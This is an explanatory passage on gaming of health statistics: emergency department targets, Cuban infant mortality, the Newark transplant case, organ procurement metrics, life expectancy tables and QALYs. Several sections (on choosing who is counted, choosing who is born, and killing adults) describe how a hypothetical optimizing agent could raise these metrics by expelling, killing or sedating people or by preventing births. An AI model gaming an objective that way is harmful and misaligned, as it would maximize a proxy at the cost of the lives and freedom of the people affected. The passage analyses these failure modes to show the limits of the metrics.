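Gaming can also grow after real improvements have been made, as it did under New Zealand's six-hour target for emergency department stays. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* used recorded lengths of stay to study four hospitals. At one, the share of patients dealt with in time rose from 55.5% just before the target to 97.8% in late 2012. At another, the share of stays recorded as exactly 360 minutes, among those recorded as 360 to 369, reached 24%. About a tenth would be expected, so the excess is a sign that staff were recording patients as leaving earlier than they did. If that pattern is common, a target may do most of its good early, and an evaluation from its first years would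 understate its risks.

### Infant deaths and stillbirths

The infant mortality rate is the number of children who die before their first birthday per 1,000 live births. Stillbirths, or late fetal deaths, count as neither live births nor infant deaths. If a newborn takes a few breaths and dies, a doctor who records a stillbirth removes one death and one birth from the calculation. In a country with 100,000 live births and 600 infant deaths, relabelling 150 of those deaths as stillbirths would cut the rate from 6.0 to 4.5 per 1,000.

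Cuba is the best-known suspected case. Its government has long presented its very low infant mortality as proof of a good health system, and doctors have had targets to meet. Roberto Gonzalez (2015), in *Infant Mortality in Cuba*, compared late fetal deaths with deaths in the first week of life. Many of the same complications cause both, so the two numbers are usually fairly close. The comparison countries had between 1.04 and 3.03 late fetal deaths for each first-week death, while Cuba had about six. Assuming Cuba's true ratio was in the normal range, Gonzalez estimated an infant mortality rate of 7.45 to 11.16 per 1,000, instead of the official 5.79.

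This evidence is indirect. Countries define stillbirths differently, and a health system that was much better at saving newborns than at preventing stillbirths would also have a high ratio. But the second explanation requires Cuba to have outdone all the comparison countries by a wide margin, so relabelling seems more likely. Even the highest corrected estimate would have been low for Latin America at the time, so Cuba could have falsified its figures and still had a good record.

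In *Cuban Infant Mortality and Longevity*, Berdine, Geloso and Powell (2018) accept the correction. Citing earlier fieldwork, they also write that Cuban doctors sometimes performed abortions without the mother's clear consent when a scan showed abnormalities, because the birth might have raised the infant mortality rate. Unlike relabelling, which changes only the records, this practice would change who is in the population.

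Statisticians can guard against relabelling by using the perinatal death rate, which counts both stillbirths and first-week deaths, so moving a death between the two categories doesn't change it. The perinatal rate does not guard against ending risky pregnancies earlier. Relabelling infant deaths also raises life expectancy, because each infant death counted takes nearly an entire lifetime off the total years lived.

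### A patient kept alive for a survival rate

ProPublica obtained recordings of meetings in which the transplant team at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey openly discussed the deadline problem. Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran, received a new heart there in September 2018 and never woke up. In April 2019, the programme's director told colleagues that they needed to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next national report on transplant survival. The director also advised against offering the family palliative care until September, a year after the operation.

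The hospital had performed 38 heart transplants in 2018, and six patients had died within a year. Its one-year survival rate was 84.2%, and a seventh death would have reduced it to 81.6%. The national figure was 91.5%. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, could audit a transplant programme whose survival rate fell too far below the expected level and, in the worst case, stop paying for transplants there. More than 20 programmes had lost this funding in the previous decade, and most of them closed.

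The director called the plan unethical but defended it by saying that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down." If future patients would have died because the programme closed, keeping one unconscious man on a ventilator might have saved more people than it harmed. But the danger to those patients came from the penalty, and the plan did nothing to make the next transplant safer. It also took a decision away from Young's family, who did not know that doctors had considered the statistics.

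ProPublica found that concern about the numbers appeared to have influenced the care of at least four patients. In one of the recordings, a surgeon recalled a lung recipient who stayed in the hospital until day 366, then went to a rehabilitation centre and died the same day. The hospital responded that selected parts of long medical discussions could mislead out of context, that it had always met the regulators' requirements, and that it was reviewing the programme.

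The Newark case is compatible with the lack of a national jump in surgical deaths after day 30. In a programme with 38 patients, each death lowers the survival rate by 2.6 percentage points, and one more death could have threatened the programme's existence. A large surgical department has far less to gain from delaying a single death.

Other transplant centres protected their survival rates by turning down patients they considered too sick or organs they considered imperfect. This may well have done more harm, since a patient who dies on the waiting list does not lower the survival rate of transplant recipients. In 2019, CMS dropped the survival standard from its rules for re-approving transplant programmes, partly because of this caution.

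### Pancreases for research

US organ procurement organizations are the non-profit groups that find potential donors in hospitals, ask families for consent and arrange for surgeons to remove the organs. There are 55, each with its own territory. Until 2020, CMS judged them partly on figures that they reported themselves and nobody verified. It then adopted two new measures, which CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026) explains in detail:

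$$\text{donation rate} = \frac{\text{donors}}{\text{donor potential}} \qquad \text{transplantation rate} = \frac{\text{organs transplanted}}{\text{donor potential}}$$

Donor potential is the number of people aged 75 or under who die in the territory's hospitals from causes compatible with donation, such as strokes, heart disease and injuries. CMS takes this number from death certificates. A group in the top quarter on both rates keeps its territory, any other group at or above the median on both has to compete for its territory, and a group below the median on either loses its certification. CMS sets these thresholds from the previous year's results and allows for chance variation.

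Death certificates made the denominator much harder for the groups to manipulate, but the numerators had a loophole. A 2004 law required CMS to give the groups credit for pancreases used in research on islet cells, which make insulin. Under the 2020 rule, a person whose pancreas went to research counted as a donor even if nobody received any of their organs. The pancreas also counted as an organ transplanted, with the same weight as a transplanted heart.

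A group with a donor potential of 2,000 and 240 donors would have a donation rate of 12.0%, just under the 2022 median of 12.49%. Fifteen more people who donate only a pancreas for research would raise the rate to 12.75%. Leaving aside the allowance for chance, the group would move from failing to passing on that measure without supplying any more organs to patients.

In 2020, CMS expected these pancreases to have a minimal effect, because the number had been falling. The groups reported 562 that year and 573 in 2021, then 1,448 in 2022, 1,819 in 2023 and 2,004 in 2024. Clinical trials of islet cells did not increase to match; CMS found 16 active trials in October 2023 and four in November 2025. Laboratory research doesn't need a trial, so these figures don't prove that the pancreases went unused, but it seems unlikely that scientists' demand happened to more than triple just after the organs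 began to count towards certification.

Senate investigators reviewed documents from 17 organ procurement organizations. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden-Grassley Report Exposes How Organ Procurement Organizations Game the System* (2025), the organizations reported an 850% increase in research pancreases but could not point to a corresponding benefit for research. Many of the organs went to outside clearinghouses and tissue banks, and the organizations then had little or no way of checking what happened to them.

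The groups' trade association, the Association of Organ Procurement Organizations, rejected the accusation, saying that its members had followed the rule as written and offered organs to researchers only when the organs could not go to a patient (AOPO, 2025). It had warned in 2020 that counting research pancreases could distort the measures. It said the groups responded immediately when CMS clarified in January 2024 that only islet cell research counted.

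The warning attributes much of the problem to the rule but does not explain the increase. The association's statement also does not explain why researchers suddenly needed so many more pancreases. An optimizer follows a rule as written, and the numbers could stop tracking transplants without most of the groups breaking any law.

In January 2026, CMS proposed to stop counting research pancreases in the transplantation rate, writing that groups may have used them to mask their performance. Pancreases used for genuine islet cell research would still count in the donation rate, and the groups would have to keep records to prove that use. AOPO (2026) objected that treating the two rates differently could itself encourage gaming, and said that neither rate should include research pancreases. That would be cleaner, but CMS believes the 2004 law requires it to count them somewhere.

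AOPO also criticised the denominator, donor potential, because it includes many people who could never have donated. Organ donation is possible only if the patient was on a ventilator, and death certificates do not record this. If the share of people who could not have donated differs between territories, a group can look bad because of where it works. This objection has some merit, but the information that would make the denominator fairer would come from hospitals and the groups themselves, who could manipulate it.

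The 2020 rule seems to have done some good. According to CMS, the median transplantation rate rose by 7.3% between 2021 and 2023, compared with 1% between 2017 and 2019, and the median donation rate rose by 11%, compared with 2.6%. Part of this came from the loophole. The groups reported 1,246 more research pancreases in 2023 than in 2021, equal to about 3% of the transplants performed in 2023, which could account for a sizeable part of the increase in the transplantation rate. But the number of transplants patients received also rose, from 42,889 in 2022 to 48,150 in 2024, which research pancreases cannot explain. The rule can't be responsible for all of that increase, because donation had been growing for years before it.

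Neither rate includes harm to potential donors, and CMS checks safety through separate inspections. In August 2026, the US health department began to decertify Network for Hope, which procures organs in Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states, over what the department described as persistent failures in evaluating donors and reviewing safety incidents. The group disputes the findings and plans to appeal (Vikram, 2026, *HHS Begins Decertifying Organ Donation Group Over Safety Failures*). An agent that optimized only the two rates would have no reason to check carefully whether a patient was really beyond saving.

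### Choosing who is counted

The surgeons, doctors and procurement groups in these cases could alter the group being counted only slightly. A more powerful agent could choose who was in it. A population's death rate falls when people with an above-average risk of dying are removed or people with a below-average risk are added. An agent minimizing the crude rate would therefore expel everyone whose risk was above average. This would lower the average, so some of those who remained would now be above it, and the agent would expel them too. If it continued, only the people with the lowest risk would be left. In most countries these are healthy children of about ten, and the agent would have to replace them as they grew up.

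The agent could bring the death rate to zero without killing anyone. In the country where everyone lives to exactly 80, it could move each resident across the border on their 79th birthday. Nobody would die in the country again, though everyone would still live to 80. If expulsion were difficult, the agent could change the definition of a resident, or kill the sick just before the counting period began. If the period is long enough, even killing them during it can lower the measured death rate, because the year with many deaths is followed by years with fewer.

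Minimizing the crude death rate and minimizing the number of deaths can lead to opposite policies. An agent minimizing all future deaths would prevent births. An agent minimizing the crude rate might start by encouraging them, because in a country with decent medicine a baby is less likely to die this year than the average resident.

Age-standardisation gives each age group a fixed weight, so the agent couldn't lower the death rate by replacing old people with children. But the agent could still choose who was in each group. It could give a country the lowest standardised death rate in the world by keeping only a few exceptionally healthy people of every age there and moving everyone else out before they died.

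## Life expectancy and healthy life expectancy

Life expectancy avoids the main problem with the crude death rate, because it does not depend on how many old people a country has. Statisticians also do not have to choose a standard population to calculate it. They use a life table, which follows an imaginary group of newborns until the last one dies.

### Building a life table

The table below applies one year's death rates, invented for the example, to 100,000 newborns. Actual life tables often use single years of age, but the steps are the same.

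| Age | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Alive at the start | Deaths in the age group | Years lived in the age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 1 | 100,000 | 1,980 | 1,980,200 |
| 20–39 | 2 | 98,020 | 3,844 | 1,921,960 |
| 40–59 | 5 | 94,176 | 8,969 | 1,793,830 |
| 60–79 | 25 | 85,207 | 34,083 | 1,363,310 |
| 80 and over | 125 | 51,124 | 51,124 | 408,992 |
| Total | | | 100,000 | 7,468,292 |

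The first step is to turn each yearly death rate *m* into the chance *q* of dying at some point in an age group that spans *n* years. If people who die in the age group do so halfway through it on average, then

$$q = \frac{nm}{1 + nm/2}$$

For ages 60 to 79, the probability of dying is (20 × 0.025) ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.025) = 0.4. (Multiplying 20 by 0.025 would give 0.5, which is too high because the group shrinks as its members die.) So 40% of the 85,207 people who reach 60 die before 80, and 51,124 survive. The survivors each live 20 years in the age group and the others live 10 on average, for a total of 1,363,310 years. People who reach 80 have a death rate of 0.125 a year, so they live another 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8 years on average. Dividing the years lived in all age groups by the number of newborns gives a life expectancy of 74.7 years.

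This calculation does not use the country's actual age distribution. Heuveline (2023), in *Interpreting changes in life expectancy during temporary mortality shocks*, therefore calls life expectancy a pure measure of mortality conditions. The death rates also determine how much weight each death gets. In this table, saving a newborn adds about 75 years to the total and saving an 80-year-old adds 8, so an agent pursuing life expectancy would value the newborn's life about nine times as highly.

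### Period and cohort life expectancy

The figure of 74.7 years is a period life expectancy, calculated from a single year's death rates. Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of people born in a given year. Statisticians can project it, but they cannot calculate it exactly until everyone in that group has died, which takes more than a century.

Period life expectancy is not a forecast of how long newborns will live, because a baby born in 2020 will not turn 60 until 2080, when death rates may have changed. If death rates above age 60 halve before the newborns in the table reach that age, they will live 82.7 years on average, eight years longer than the period figure.

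### A year and a half, or a week?

US life expectancy fell from 78.8 years in 2019 to 77.3 in 2020, according to provisional figures in the CDC's *Life Expectancy in the U.S. Declined a Year and Half in 2020* (2021). This was the largest one-year fall since the Second World War, and it sounds as if the average American lost a year and a half of life.

The United States lost about a week of life per person in 2020. It had about 530,000 more deaths that year than in 2019, according to The Week's *U.S. life expectancy saw 'staggering decline' in 2020, CDC says*. Heuveline cites an estimate that people who died of COVID-19 would otherwise have lived another 11.7 years on average. If that applies to all the extra deaths, the country lost 6.2 million life-years, or 6.8 days for each of its roughly 331 million people. The physician Peter Bach put the loss at about five days, in an article quoted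 by The Volokh Conspiracy's *CDC Estimated a One-Year Decline in Life Expectancy in 2020*.

The loss of about a week per person and the drop of about a year and a half in life expectancy come from the same deaths. The imaginary newborns in the life table live through about 78 pandemic years in a row, and losing 6.8 days in each adds up to almost a year and a half. The match is partly luck, because the real population has a different mix of ages from the imaginary one.

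Bach called the CDC's assumption "assuredly wrong" and its figure certain to mislead. But in a passage quoted in FlowingData's *About that one year decline in life expectancy* (2021), Bach also defended the method as a useful early warning of what will happen if nothing changes. That warning makes sense for slow trends such as rising obesity, but little sense for a pandemic, even one that lasts several years. *Life expectancy changes since COVID-19* reports that some countries recovered from their 2020 losses while others went on to lose more.

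Heuveline suggests reading the 2.7-year fall in US life expectancy between 2019 and 2021 as a measure of how prematurely people died in 2021, averaged over everyone who died and adjusted for age. An estimated 511,232 of the 3,455,604 US deaths that year, or 14.8%, would not have occurred under pre-pandemic conditions. If each of those people lost 11.7 years, the average loss across everyone who died was 1.73 years. Heuveline attributes the difference between 1.73 and 2.7 years mostly to the real population being older than the life table's, so that its extra deaths came later in life.

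In an earlier paper, *The Mean Unfulfilled Lifespan (MUL)*, Heuveline (2021) objects to the loss per head because it includes all the survivors, who lost nothing. This is a good reason not to tell a bereaved family that the loss was five days of life. But the loss per head is more useful to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing the next pandemic, because multiplying it by the population gives the total life-years lost.

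### Healthy life expectancy

Life expectancy includes all years of life, whatever a person's health, while healthy life expectancy counts only the years in good health. The usual way to calculate healthy life expectancy is Sullivan's method, which multiplies the years lived in each age group by the share of people of that age who are healthy according to a survey.

$$\text{healthy life expectancy} = \frac{1}{l_0}\sum_a h_a L_a$$

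Here *l*₀ is the number of newborns, *L*ₐ is the years lived in age group *a*, and *h*ₐ is the share of people in that group who are healthy. If surveys find that these shares are 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% for the table's five age groups, a newborn can expect 60.3 healthy years and 14.4 years in poorer health.

Sullivan's method is popular because it needs only one round of survey data (Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy, 2022, *Well-Being Adjusted Health Expectancy*). Other methods follow the same people over time to measure the rates at which they fall ill and recover. Both approaches give similar results unless those rates change quickly. Sullivan's method can then mislead, because many of the people who are ill today fell ill years ago, when the rates were different.

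Healthy life expectancy can reflect improvements that life expectancy does not. Programme C, which treated 1,000 chronically ill people without saving any lives, did not raise life expectancy, but it would raise healthy life expectancy if the treatment moved patients across the threshold from ill to healthy. That threshold is arbitrary, however, and everyone classed as ill counts the same. A year with a bad knee might score zero, the same as a year in a coma or a year lost to death.

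Health-adjusted life expectancy counts each year in poorer health as a fraction of a healthy year. If that fraction is 0.7, the total in the example is 60.3 + 0.7 × 14.4 = 70.4 years. Someone has to choose the weights, and Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy describe a long dispute over whether to ask the public, health professionals or patients. They would base the weights on how satisfied people in each state of health are with their lives.

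Both versions depend on survey answers, and people with the same condition may answer differently depending on what they regard as normal. The European Union's version is based on whether people report that a health problem has limited their usual activities for at least six months. The survey covers only private households, so a country could improve its figure by moving sick people into care homes.

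### England's 2010 targets

Governments have used life expectancy as a target as well as a statistic. In 2004, the British government aimed to raise life expectancy in England to 78.6 years for men and 82.5 for women by 2010 (Smith and Busse, *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health*, 2010). By 2007–09, life expectancy had reached 78.0 years for men and 82.1 for women (Department of Health, *Mortality Monitoring Bulletin*, 2010).

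A second target was to reduce the gap in life expectancy between the Spearhead areas and England as a whole by at least 10% between 1995–97 and 2009–11. The Spearhead areas were 70 local authorities that the government chose for their especially poor health and high deprivation, and they had 28% of England's population. The Department of Health's *Tackling Health Inequalities* (2008) measured the gap as a percentage of England's life expectancy. For men, the gap had to fall from 2.57% to 2.32%.

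Only deaths up to 31 December 2011 counted towards the target, which favoured treating middle-aged and older adults over preventing disease in the young. Keeping teenagers from smoking, for example, would have contributed almost nothing. The department acknowledged that the target "gives a shorter term focus on those who already have disease". According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling inequalities in life expectancy in areas with the worst health* (2010), the plan had three main parts: prescribing 40% more drugs for high blood pressure, prescribing 40% more for high cholesterol, and doubling the capacity of stop-smoking services.

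This did not make the treatments a bad choice. The National Audit Office estimated that they would cost about £24 million a year, while health authorities in the Spearhead areas were spending £3.9 billion on circulatory and respiratory conditions. The government also had a separate target for infant deaths and spent heavily on early education and reducing child poverty. Some kinds of prevention also work quickly. The King's Fund, a health think tank, points to evidence in its comments on the government's current 10-year health plan that public health policies can have cost-effective results within five years.

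Because the target was a gap in life expectancy, gains elsewhere made it harder to meet. Between 1995–97 and 2005–07, women's life expectancy rose by 2.1 years in Rotherham, a Spearhead area, and by 6.4 years in wealthy Kensington and Chelsea. An agent scored only on the gap could close it by shortening lives in Kensington and Chelsea.

The choice of metric also affected whether the gap between the Spearhead areas and the country as a whole seemed to be growing. Between 1995–97 and 2006–08, the gap in men's life expectancy widened by 7%, but the gap in their age-standardised death rates narrowed by 11.3%, from 142 to 126 deaths per 100,000. Both figures came from the same death records. Death rates fell by similar percentages in the Spearhead areas and nationally, which reduced the difference in deaths per 100,000. But the Spearhead rate fell slightly less, so it ended up higher relative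 to the national rate.

Meeting the target in full would still have left out many people with poor health, because fewer than half of the wards with the lowest life expectancy were in Spearhead areas. Buck points out in *Did Labour's Spearhead health inequalities policy miss the target* that the target also ignored inequality within each area. Between 2001–05 and 2005–09, the life expectancy gap between the richest and poorest parts of a local authority grew by an average of 0.4 years.

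*Investigating the impact of the English health inequalities strategy* (Barr, Higgerson and Whitehead, 2017) used later data and found that England had met the target for men but not for women. In 2010 the policy had looked like a failure. The later data included population estimates revised after the 2011 census. Correcting the number of living people can change life expectancy even if the number of deaths stays the same.

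Barr and colleagues also compared the poorest fifth of areas with the rest of England. They preferred this comparison because the government had chosen the Spearhead areas partly for their bad figures in 1995–97. Some of those figures probably reflected bad luck and would have tended to improve anyway. For men, the life expectancy gap between the poorest areas and the rest grew by 0.57 months a year before 2004, shrank by 0.91 months a year from 2004 to 2012, then seems to have started growing again. This is consistent with the strategy having worked, but Barr and colleagues say that economic trends may explain part of the change.

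There is little evidence that anyone has falsified life expectancy figures to meet a target. Smith and Busse mention fraud among the side effects of English health targets, but their examples concern waiting times. Cuba's suspected relabelling of infant deaths, which would also have raised its life expectancy, is probably the closest case. Life expectancy may have escaped gaming partly because local managers had so little control over it, a limitation that a more powerful agent would not have. Smith and Busse report that managers concentrated on parts of health care that were easier to manage.

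### Choosing who is born

Suppose 500 of every 1,000 newborns are robust and will live to 90, and the other 500 are frail and will live to 60. Their average lifespan is 75 years. An agent trying to raise this cohort's life expectancy could consider the following options.

| Action | Births | Total years lived | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 | 75,000 | 75 |
| Kill the frail at birth | 1,000 | 45,000 | 45 |
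| Prevent the frail from being born | 500 | 45,000 | 90 |
| Cure the frail, who then live to 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 | 90 |

Killing the frail at birth lowers life expectancy because each of them still counts as a person who lived zero years. Preventing their births removes them from the calculation, so it scores as well as curing them, although the cure doubles the total years lived. If prevention is cheaper, an agent with a limited budget will choose it.

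An agent maximizing life expectancy could raise the average by preventing the births of people likely to die younger. It could screen embryos, press women to have abortions, or pay poor couples not to have children, since children of the rich tend to live longer. Even at an average of 90, preventing the births of people with below-average expected lifespans would raise the average further, so the agent would continue until the only people born were the few with the best prospects. Philosophers disagree about whether a smaller population with a higher average is better, but an agent with this objective would always favor it.

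### Killing adults and postponing deaths

Killing adults lowers period life expectancy that year but can raise it afterwards. Suppose a quarter of the people aged 80 and over in the life table are frail and have a death rate of 350 per 1,000, while the rest have a rate of 50, which gives the table's overall rate of 125. If an agent kills all the frail people on 31 December, the death rate for everyone aged 80 and over triples to 375 per 1,000 for that year, and life expectancy falls from 74.7 to 72.0 years.

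The next year, only robust people are left, ignoring those who have since turned 80 or become frail. The group's death rate is 50 per 1,000 and life expectancy is 80.8. The gain fades as more people become frail, but an agent scored only on the second year has raised life expectancy by six years. Life expectancy averaged over the two years is 76.4, which is still higher than if the agent had killed nobody.

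An agent could raise life expectancy even further if it could postpone every death due in a year until the following January. That year's death rates would all be zero, so the life table's imaginary newborns would never die and life expectancy would be infinite. The people whose deaths were postponed would gain only about six months each on average. The life table would be treating a temporary change in death rates as permanent, as it did for the 2020 figure, but in the opposite direction.

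### What healthy life expectancy fixes

Life expectancy does not depend on population size, so a country with a thousand inhabitants can score as well as one with a billion. It also does not measure whether people are conscious or free. An agent maximizing life expectancy with reliable life-support machines could keep everyone under anaesthetic to prevent deaths from traffic, alcohol and suicide, or it could leave people awake and lock each of them in a padded room.

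Healthy life expectancy removes the incentive to keep people unconscious, since a permanently unconscious person is not healthy by any ordinary definition. This holds only if the health survey includes such people, and a survey of private households would miss those on life support in institutions. Healthy life expectancy also does not protect freedom. The European survey question covers only limitations caused by a health problem, so a healthy prisoner can truthfully report none.

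Switching from life expectancy to healthy life expectancy does nothing about population size, and it gives an agent more reason to choose who is born. An agent pursuing life expectancy has no reason to prevent the birth of a disabled child who will live to 90, but an agent pursuing healthy life expectancy does.

The version of healthy life expectancy with only two states of health can fail to reflect the killing of people who are ill. Suppose that every illness in the earlier example is permanent and that the government kills people as soon as they fall ill. Life expectancy would fall from 74.7 years to 60.3. Healthy life expectancy would stay at 60.3, because the killings would remove only years that scored zero. Health-adjusted life expectancy would fall from 70.4 to 60.3, because it gives some credit for years in poor health.

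Under either version, an optimizer could raise its score by waiting until just before the year that counts and then killing everyone who is ill. The survey would then include only healthy people, and their death rates would be no higher than before. Healthy life expectancy would rise from 60.3 years to at least 74.7.

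## Quality-adjusted life years

Health-adjusted life expectancy needs a weight for each year in poor health. Health economists have spent decades measuring such weights for the QALY. A person's QALYs are the years spent in each state of health, multiplied by that state's quality weight and added up:

$$\text{QALYs} = \sum_i q_i t_i$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the weight of state *i* and *t*ᵢ is the number of years spent in it. Someone who lives 10 years at a weight of 0.9 and then 4 years at 0.5 has 9 + 2 = 11 QALYs.

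### Where the weights come from

Most weights start with a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, on which people rate how much trouble they have in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version each area has five levels, so the answers form a five-digit profile from 11111 (no problems) to 55555, as ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains. A "value set" assigns a weight to each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles.

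The weights in a value set usually come from members of the public, who imagine being in a state of health and say what they would give up to avoid it. In a time trade-off, the interviewer offers ten years in the state or a shorter time in full health, and varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If ten years with severe back pain seem as good as seven healthy years, the weight is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in the state for certain and a treatment that either restores full health or kills at once. Someone who would accept the treatment only if it had at least an 85% chance of success gives the state a weight of 0.85.

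The gamble tends to give a higher weight than the time trade-off for the same state because people dislike risking death. With the numbers above, a cure for back pain would add 0.3 QALYs a year under the time trade-off and 0.15 under the gamble.

Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report time trade-off interviews with 1,200 British adults. The interviews covered only 102 of the 3,125 health states, and values for the rest were estimated with a statistical model.

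The model can affect a weight as much as the interviews do. Britain's older value set, for a three-level version of the questionnaire, starts at 1 and subtracts 0.081 for any departure from full health, plus a penalty for each problem. A person with some pain, some trouble with usual activities and moderate anxiety gets 1 − 0.081 − 0.123 − 0.036 − 0.071 = 0.689. If the anxiety becomes extreme, its penalty rises from 0.071 to 0.236, and the formula subtracts another 0.269 because at least one problem is extreme, so the weight drops to 0.255.

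Biz, Alava and Wailoo (2026) note in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that this extra subtraction of 0.269 applies to 211 of the 243 states in the older set. An agent scored with this set would favour patients with exactly one extreme problem over patients with two, because relieving a patient's only extreme problem also recovers the 0.269, while relieving just one of two does not.

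### States worse than death

Some people say they would rather die than live in certain states of health. To value such a state, an interviewer can ask about a life in which ten healthy years come before it. Suppose someone thinks that ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state are as good as five healthy years followed by death. The ten years in the state cancel out five healthy years, so the state's weight is (5 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.5.

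The worst state in the new UK set has a weight of −0.567, close to the old set's −0.594. But researchers disagree about how many states are worse than death. In the old set, more than a third of states were rated worse than death. *Valuing health-related quality of life* describes an earlier five-level set for England in which the share was 5.1% and the lowest weight was −0.285. NICE, which assesses treatments for England's National Health Service (NHS), declined to use that set because of concerns about its data and modelling.

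*Drop Dead* (2020), a research paper from the Office of Health Economics, argues that QALY gains can be calculated without a line between states better and worse than death. This is clearly right for a treatment that improves health without extending life, since raising a weight from 0.5 to 0.8 is the same gain as raising it from −0.2 to 0.1. But when a treatment extends life, the extra years are compared with being dead, and the position of zero determines whether they count as a benefit or a harm.

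### What NICE pays for a QALY

NICE compares the extra cost of a new treatment with the extra QALYs it produces:

$$\text{cost per QALY gained} = \frac{\text{cost}_{\text{new}} - \text{cost}_{\text{old}}}{\text{QALYs}_{\text{new}} - \text{QALYs}_{\text{old}}}$$

The woman in POST's example gained 3.02 QALYs from a new treatment. If it costs £90,600 more than her current care, the cost per QALY is £30,000.

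For years, NICE's usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The government has raised it to £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE applies the new range to both current and new appraisals. Exceptions include a range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of very rare diseases. Ministers can now direct NICE on the threshold, under regulations that the UK government (2026) brought into force in March. NICE already recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher range to add three to five.

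A higher limit may not produce more health, because the money for a new drug comes out of the rest of the NHS, where it would have helped other patients. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS was producing an extra QALY for about £13,000. The estimate is old and economists dispute it, but if it is still roughly right, other patients lose more than two QALYs for each one bought at £30,000. NICE says one aim of the increase is to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. An agent maximizing only QALYs with the NHS budget would probably set a lower limit.

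NICE is also replacing the old weights, which came from interviews in the 1990s. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt the new UK value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the drug industry's trade association.

Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past decisions with the new weights. The cost per QALY fell by an average of 11% for cancer drugs, but rose by 61% for treatments of other conditions that improved quality of life without extending life, including treatments for migraine, psoriasis and sleep apnoea.

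The reason is that the new weights are mostly higher and closer together. Suppose an illness had a weight of 0.5 untreated and 0.8 treated, and the new weights are 0.65 and 0.85. Treating it for a year used to gain 0.3 QALYs and now gains 0.2. Keeping an untreated patient alive for another year used to gain 0.5 and now gains 0.65. A drug for cancer could therefore displace a drug for psoriasis, even though no patient's health has changed. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, but argues that the new set still reflects what the public values more accurately.

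### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to use this kind of arithmetic to run a public health programme in the early 1990s. The state wanted its Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes, to cover everyone below the poverty line. It planned to fund this by no longer paying for the treatments that offered the least benefit for their cost. A commission ranked more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, using quality weights from a telephone survey of residents.

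The physician David Hadorn described the draft ranking in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Capping a decayed tooth ranked one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. The commission estimated that a cap cost $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 QALYs. It estimated that the surgery cost $4,015 and improved quality of life by 0.71 for 48 years, a gain of 34 QALYs. Both treatments therefore cost roughly $118 per QALY.

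The commission's data were crude, and bad cost estimates may have caused some of the odd rankings, but better data would not remove the problem. For the price of one operation, Oregon could cap 105 teeth, which at 0.32 QALYs each comes to about 34 QALYs. Most people would save the woman, but the two options are equally good when ranked by total QALYs. This method relies on the assumption that enough small benefits to different people can equal the benefit of saving a life.

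The people with bad teeth are real too, and a health service that always put rescue first could spend its whole budget on rescue. These are good reasons to count small benefits in the total, but they don't show that enough of them can outweigh a death.

The total also doesn't depend on who benefits. Ten QALYs count the same whether they go to someone who has been ill since childhood or to someone who has always been healthy. This is impartial in the sense that nobody's QALY counts for more than anyone else's. Critics argue that worse-off people have a stronger claim to help, and NICE partly agrees, since it gives extra weight to treatments for severe conditions.

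The interviews behind the weights cannot settle this, because interviewers ask people about their own health and not about how to share out care. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that these two kinds of question can produce conflicting answers. When researchers ask how the health service should care for dying patients, many people put better quality of life ahead of longer life, but the new weights, which are based on personal choices, push spending towards longer life.

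Oregon's commission abandoned the cost-per-QALY ranking and moved life-saving treatments up the list. The federal government still rejected the plan in August 1992, saying the survey weights could discriminate against disabled people. It approved a version without the weights in March 1993.

### The disability objection

The federal government's concern follows from the formula. Suppose two people will die without a treatment that would give each of them 20 more years. One would live those years at a weight of 0.9, and the other, who has a permanent disability, at a weight of 0.6. Saving the first person yields 18 QALYs and saving the second yields 12. If a health system should not value an equal extension of life less because the patient is disabled, it should not allocate life-saving treatment by QALYs.

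The National Council on Disability (NCD), an independent US federal agency, made this case in 2019 and warned that insurers' use of QALYs was limiting access to care. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US non-profit that assesses drug prices, replied that cost-effectiveness analysis should never discriminate against disabled people, but that patients need to know whether a treatment makes their lives better or worse. It argued that discarding the measures would mean ignoring patients' own experience. That is a good argument for measuring quality of life, but it doesn't justify giving the disabled patient 12 QALYs instead of 18.

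A different reply is that the formula often favours disabled people, because they have more room to improve. Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) searched a large registry of published cost-effectiveness analyses that reported results for disabled and non-disabled patients separately. In 9 of the 11 they examined, treating the disabled group gained more QALYs, cost less per QALY, or was both cheaper and more effective. They conclude that QALYs do not inherently disadvantage disabled patients. Eleven analyses is a small sample, though, and a favourable average across many kinds of treatment does not help a person who needs a transplant and will still be disabled afterwards.

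Critics also argue that the weights are wrong. *A Patient's Perspective of Measuring Health Outcomes* objects that they come from people who have never experienced the states they are judging. Disabled people often rate their own lives more highly than the public expects. But a single weight *w* sets both the credit for extending life with a condition, *w* per year, and the credit for curing it, 1 − *w* per year, so increasing one reduces the other. Raising *w* from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, makes extending a disabled person's life worth a third more and halves the value of a cure.

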